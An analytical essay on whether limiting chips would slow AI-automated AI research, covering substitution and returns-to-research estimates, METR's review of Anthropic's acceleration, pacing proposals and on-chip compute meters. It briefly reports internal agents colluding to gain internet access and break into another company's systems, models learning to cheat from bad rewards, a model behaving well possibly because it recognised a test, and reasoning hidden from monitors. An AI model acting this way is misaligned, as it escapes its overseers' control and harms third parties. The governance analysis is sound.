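Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff and companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. The estimate of σ is the slope of the line relating compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices, with both on logarithmic scales.

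The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that compute and labour are strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. This number is E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute), where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. The biggest models grew so fast that each near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The resulting estimate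 of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Whether limiting compute slows research done by AI depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the biggest models. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but researchers already make some useful extrapolations from very small ones. AI could also become better at extrapolating than people are. If it could learn as much from experiments that used half the compute, it could run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips.

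The data are also too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Their headcounts also mixed researchers with other staff, and they compiled many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

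Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the ratio in the press report, unless the two sources define research and training differently.

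The second estimate seems closer to how AI research works. If raw compute, which the first estimate uses, were the right measure, adding the size of the biggest models should have made little difference, but it moved σ from 2.58 to about zero. However, the first estimate has better data. With four companies whose staff, chips and models all grew over the same few years, it is hard to separate the effects of these three factors statistically.

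### Whether the research feeds on itself

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Diminishing returns slow this process, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. The parameter r, the returns to research, shows which effect is stronger.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, defines the returns to software research as r, where doubling research input makes software 2^r times as efficient. Software is more efficient when it needs less computation to produce the same result. At r = 1.5, doubling the input makes software about 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the next doubling of input requires, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.5, efficiency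 rises only about 1.4-fold, which is too little for the next doubling, so progress slows down.

The definition is based on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is software efficiency, its increase per unit of time is proportional to A^(1 − β) × F^λ. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In most versions λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If AI does all the research and F grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A rises over time when λ is greater than β, which means that the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

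Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

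These calculations already hold the number of chips constant. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that experimental compute never grows, so all the acceleration comes from software. A complete freeze on new chips would therefore not prevent a software intelligence explosion if r is above 1 and labour can replace experiments. Taking chips away would still delay it. In the Jones model, a developer that loses half its chips takes twice as long to reach a given level of efficiency if λ = 1, and 1.4 times as long if λ = 0.5.

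Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about their own estimates. They measured research input by the number of published papers in each field, which misses ideas that came from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique that drew heavily on computer vision. Their output data is also weak, since they had only an average rate of software progress over several years and had to assume that the rate was constant.

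They estimated r a second way, using OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a continuous annual rate of about 1.1 (a tripling each year), compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so combined inputs grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

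Moreover, these estimates of r come from a period when compute was growing fast along with everything else. If experimental compute stops growing while AI labour multiplies, r no longer describes the whole feedback. At σ = 1, only the share of research that depends on labour benefits, and by Ho and Whitfill's reckoning that is about a third. Dividing r by three puts every one of their estimates below 1. Together with the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive, this gives the following picture of full automation under a freeze on experimental compute:

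| σ | Feedback with experimental compute frozen | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r of about 1.2 to 1.9 in full | Progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | About a third of that, 0.4 to 0.6 | Progress continues but slows |
| Below 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | Progress accelerates only if old discoveries make new ones easier fast enough by themselves |

Whitfill and Wu find the exception in the bottom row fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could also have set off an explosion.

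The table describes where progress ends up, but progress can still be fast before then. With σ at 0.8, research could speed up many times over before nearing the ceiling. A freeze on chips that guarantees an eventual slowdown might therefore do little in the first year or two, when governments would most need time.

### What past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI took a different approach and counted how much compute past discoveries used. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that anyone could download. For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

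Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. That is 250,000 times less than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, and the whole machine was less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. But some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

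Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting each project to either the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for such research.

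This makes it harder to stop algorithmic progress with a training threshold, although the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Those levels are still 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train the most advanced models in 2025.

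The count probably understates how much compute research uses. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and work that companies keep secret. It also excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills, often by reinforcement learning. But the researchers in the sample had plenty of chips, so they may have used more compute than they needed. Under a strict cap, they would probably run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose problems that need less compute.

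Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a compute cap that still allowed half of the innovations on Barnett's list could prevent most of the progress.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues models an extreme version of this idea. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or A × T, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of chips. In the alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so if training compute stays fixed, capability can never exceed T². A freeze on chips would therefore limit capability even if AI could do research without any experiments.

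There is evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales than at small ones, but the same appendix notes that this may be because researchers expected to have more chips each year and looked for methods that suit large scales. If they had expected fewer chips, they might have looked for methods that suit small scales, and AIs doing research under a compute cap could do the same.

### The models of 2026

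Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between using chips for training, for experiments, and for running the AI systems that do the research, which earlier models tended to merge. A shortage of chips for any of these uses could slow progress. They work out how useful AI must be to its own developers for progress to accelerate without more chips or human staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

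The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the returns to research, the gain in research effort from one extra point of capability, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues set the first to about 1 and the third to about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. The evidence suggests it is about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely exaggerating.

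On these figures, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but it was close. Using Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.9 for language models instead of 1 would lower the threshold to about 8%, and the average gain per point would then exceed it. The gain per point may also have increased over time, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, it would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

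An experiment by the evaluation organisation METR suggests a limit on what AI labour can do. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about the next generation of systems.

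*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that many weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In its model, AI must improve in both capability, which lets it do more of the tasks in AI research, and efficiency, which lets the same chips do more work on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

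Returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Returns on efficiency are just above it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The ranges for those inputs only reflect how far published estimates disagree, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion that the other conditions allow.

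A research cycle also takes time, whatever its inputs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the time that AI needs to go once round the loop of building and deploying a better successor. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity by a certain date, as in the earlier example of a widening lead, only if the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each cycle has a minimum length, growth can be very fast without ever taking that form. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for an exponent equal to 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Ho and Whitfill's is 1.5. Both have their threshold at 1.)

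Chip limits could directly lengthen a cycle. A training run that needs a fixed number of operations takes about twice as long on half as many chips, and the longest runs already take three months or more. Developers could respond by training smaller models, using more efficient methods, or repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

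Besides improving its own software, AI could speed up its development by helping design better chips and by earning money to buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several such feedback loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

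Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. These are judgements, not measurements, but their order matters for policy because the two loops rated most likely to sustain acceleration need new chips, which governments can restrict at the factory. Those loops are also the slowest, because building factories takes years. A limit on chip production might therefore do little to slow a sudden burst of software progress, but considerably slow the longer expansion that could follow.

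### Measuring σ directly

Every forecast from these models assumes that a relationship observed over a narrow range will hold far outside it. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- or threefold a year while their computing power also grew quickly, but nobody has seen research labour grow 100-fold or 1,000-fold with the number of chips fixed. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model has no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it absurdly predicts boundless progress in minutes, although experiments would still take time to finish.

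Experiments could narrow the uncertainty about whether limiting compute slows research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but the large runs would need as many chips as a leading developer has. Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper experiments, such as ones that use AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

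Most of the other missing evidence is in the companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. A government trying to slow AI-driven research by limiting chips would need the same figures to know whether limiting experiments was enough or whether it also had to limit the chips that run the AI researchers.

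## Laboratory records: compute and the acceleration of AI research

In 2026 Anthropic showed METR some of the figures that outside economists lack. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

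### The estimate of a doubled pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal, such as making a program pass a set of tests. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also analysed the data in other ways and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

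Adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in spring 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the causes are additive, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice.

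Chips could be one such factor. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Steady growth would tend to produce steady progress, so it does not explain an acceleration by itself. But fourfold is an average over several years. Extra compute could account for part of the change if spending grew faster after October 2025, or if Anthropic moved chips from serving customers to research.

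METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not give readers enough evidence to judge this, though METR itself may have seen enough. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

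The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to compute governance. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But that finding concerns a company whose compute budget was quadrupling every year. A company with plenty of chips may show no sign of a shortage and still slow down badly if somebody caps its supply.

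### Evidence from outside the company

Epoch AI tested for acceleration using data that Anthropic does not control. It compared four measures of AI progress with a straight-line trend from 2023 onwards, and three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate because several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

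This offers only limited support for METR's finding. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, when AI did far less of the research, so Epoch's speed-up may reflect a better training method that people invented. The speed-up also began during METR's baseline period. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Epoch's benchmarking showed no further speed-up as of August 2026. That was too early to include Anthropic's strongest released models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Epoch's public scores cannot include models that companies keep private.

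Comparing AECI with the public index is not enough to check it, either. According to notes on Anthropic's model card, under the heading *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its data overlap too little with Epoch's for the scores to be directly comparable.

Interviews provide older evidence, but from several companies. Field and colleagues spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and current and former staff of leading AI companies. Compute came up as a possible limit on AI-driven research in 11 of the interviews, more than twice as often as data. Some of these researchers saw a shortage of compute as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

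In ten interviews, researchers described a choice between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. That would give companies a strong reason to keep their best research models for internal use, and 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to do so increasingly. Others thought companies would still have to release their models because they need revenue to satisfy investors.

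These opinions come from a small and unrepresentative group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some through personal contacts, and had one person devise the categories for the answers. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The opinions are more useful for identifying the trade-off than for estimating its size.

The trade-off between research and serving customers complicates any limit on a company's total compute. A company that lost a fifth of its chips could make the whole cut from those serving customers and leave its research untouched, at least until it ran short of money. At present, a government can find out how a company divides its chips only by asking the company.

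### Checking a company's account of itself

Some companies publish relevant figures. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

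Outside access has already revealed problems. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

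Some internal evidence can be weak. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model.

A company's records can show fairly well how its models scored, when it had them, how many chips it used, and what it used them for. Outsiders who see the original records can redo the calculations. It is much harder to tell from the records why progress sped up, or how much it would have slowed with half the chips, because nobody ran the company that way. One developer's records also can't show whether its rivals are accelerating.

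Readers who see only the published version have to trust METR's judgement, and politicians have begun to object. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) proposed that the committee read the full version in confidence and asked for it by 11 December. That would be reasonable if the evidence must be kept only from rivals. Regulators could use a similar arrangement to see how companies allocate their compute.

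### Small training runs, large budgets

On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures more directly relevant to rules about compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, and without restraining its research in any other way.

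That number is the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws that put safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that a rule relying on the threshold alone can miss capable models. McCandlish cites an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete security tests separately, worked together to gain internet access and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the threshold.

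Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But lower thresholds also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, the range Barnett cites, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets between seven months and two years of progress.

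In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure referred only to "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since then might reduce this to 10²⁶. Secret projects would then be easier than many people had assumed, but still large.

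An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. That would occupy 25,000 H100s for nearly four months and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $140 million.

By comparison, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, enough to pay for almost 300 such runs. Much of that money goes on serving customers, but research also involves much more than the final run. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning. The final training run has therefore become a poor measure of a developer's total effort, which still depends on chips.

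A developer can therefore stay below a training threshold for single runs by using better algorithms, and can use all its other chips to discover those algorithms. A limit on total compute would force it to give up some experiments, AI researchers or customers. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in the sample would have been possible under a tight cap on each project. This finding does not directly apply to a cap on a company's total compute, which would also restrict how many projects the company could run at once.

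How much a limit on total compute would slow AI research is uncertain. It depends on how much research a company would give up to keep its customers and, while people still do part of the work, on how easily labour can replace experiments (σ). The limit would also not take away algorithms that developers already know.

### What to limit when pacing AI

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP finds three claims behind their letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace is a good response. IFP notes that the letter does not specifically justify any of them. The request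 is general enough to cover many policies, so it does not settle whether governments should limit chips, models or something else. The letter is useful as evidence mainly because so many people with inside knowledge were worried enough to sign it.

Under IFP's own plan, the government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand its effects. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. A ban on new data centres would slow research, but IFP opposes one because it would also take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

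The plan would avoid much of the economic cost of taking chips away, but it would be harder to enforce. A chip can serve customers one day and run research agents the next, and the two uses look much the same from outside the data centre. The incentives would also have to be strong, because a company would lose a great deal by selling compute to customers if it is worth ten times as much in research as it costs, as one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested. IFP's 23 recommendations include more transparency about automated research, better technology for monitoring compute and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify its use. Checking similar promises in other countries would be even harder.

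OpenAI's proposal would limit the models themselves. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the measure and responds to the proposal.

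Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. The loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options, so lower is better. The measure has advantages for pacing, as 机器之心 explains. It sums up broad ability in one number, it does not reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. It also applies however few chips developers use, so they could not get around it by training more efficiently.

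Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses everything reinforcement learning adds. The figures for four OpenAI models show the problem:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

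Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. They could change the last part of pretraining, or train on a slightly different objective, so that the model's loss looked worse without making the finished product worse. Customers do not pay for low loss, but to get a worse score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a weaker model or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

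The last objection is that limiting pretraining could make models less safe. Laboratories that could not improve pretraining would probably put smaller models through more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models with similar post-training, the larger ones behaved better, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Stronger pretrained models may, however, do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it, which is one reason OpenAI wants to limit them.

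The argument about gaming seems strong, while the safety argument needs more evidence than four models from one company. Neither objection applies in the same way to a limit on total compute. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so a developer could not escape such a limit by shifting from pretraining to reinforcement learning. However, a limit on compute would not stop a capable model that was trained with little compute. A limit on capabilities could, so the two would work better together than either would alone.

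Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding other measures: broad capability scores after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up its own development. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Testing unreleased models matters because Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, and rules that applied only at release would not have covered it.

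Anthropic has also said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Kaplan supports a pause of some days before a company uses any new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. During either delay, the company's chips could keep running experiments with older models. To find out how much the delay had slowed research, the evaluators would need records of what those chips did.

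## Chip counts: how soon a late mechanism would cover the world's computing power

A meter built into every chip could record how a developer divides its computing power between research and serving customers. But if the meter needs new hardware, chips sold before it is ready won't have one. How much that matters depends on how many old chips there are, how quickly new ones outnumber them, and what people can still do with the old chips.

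### Who owns the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use data from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* to put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. This figure is in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.5 chips. The total is consistent with estimated sales up to about the end of 2025.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to a named company and attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so a rule for chip owners would reach them mainly through their suppliers.

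Epoch AI's *AI chips* has newer figures by country, which come from customs records and data on domestic production. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is only 5.5% in the count by owner, probably in large part because that count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 raises that share to about 9%.

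Neither count shows who uses chips remotely from another country. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### How the counts are made

Chip designers rarely publish their sales by model, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers them from revenue, prices, company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so these sales come to 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

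Most of the intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed some of its shipments. The Amazon figures are the least reliable. The Huawei intervals come with a note that users should not take them "too literally".

The counts also cover only the five largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and don't account for retired chips. They record deliveries, and a delivered chip can take weeks or months to go into service. The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it compares chips by rated peak speed and leaves out differences in memory and in communication between chips.

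These errors affect the calculations below differently. If every total were 30% too high, the growth rate would still be right, and so would any estimate of the share of computing power a new mechanism would reach. But the estimated number of chips without the mechanism would be 30% too high.

### How fast the stock is growing

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An older estimate of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1) includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

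Growth in the stock has been slowing towards that rate. The stock grew about 2.9-fold in 2025, from 6.9 million H100-equivalents (the sum of the sales that Epoch AI lists by chip model) to 20.2 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

Growth could slow further. There is some sign that it already has, but the change is not statistically significant, and *Epoch AI* notes that it may be a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, show up in the accounts. Faster growth would be hard to pay for, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

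### The share a new mechanism would reach

Suppose that every new chip carries the mechanism from some starting date. Let S be the stock on that date, g the factor by which the total stock grows each year, and d the fraction of old chips that owners retire each year. After t years the total is S × g^t, and S × (1 − d)^t of it consists of old chips. The share with the mechanism is therefore

1 − ((1 − d)/g)^t

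If nobody retires any chips (d = 0), the formula gives these results:

| Yearly growth of the stock (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (a sharp slowdown) | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2.6 (latest figure) | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 3.3 (older estimate) | 70% | 91% | 97% |

Retiring old chips makes little difference while the stock grows this fast. At g = 2.6, retiring a tenth of them each year raises the share of computing power covered after three years from 94% to 96%.

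New chips would supply most of the world's capacity for running AI agents even sooner. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power. If that growth continued, chips with the mechanism would supply 78% of the capacity after one year and 95% after two.

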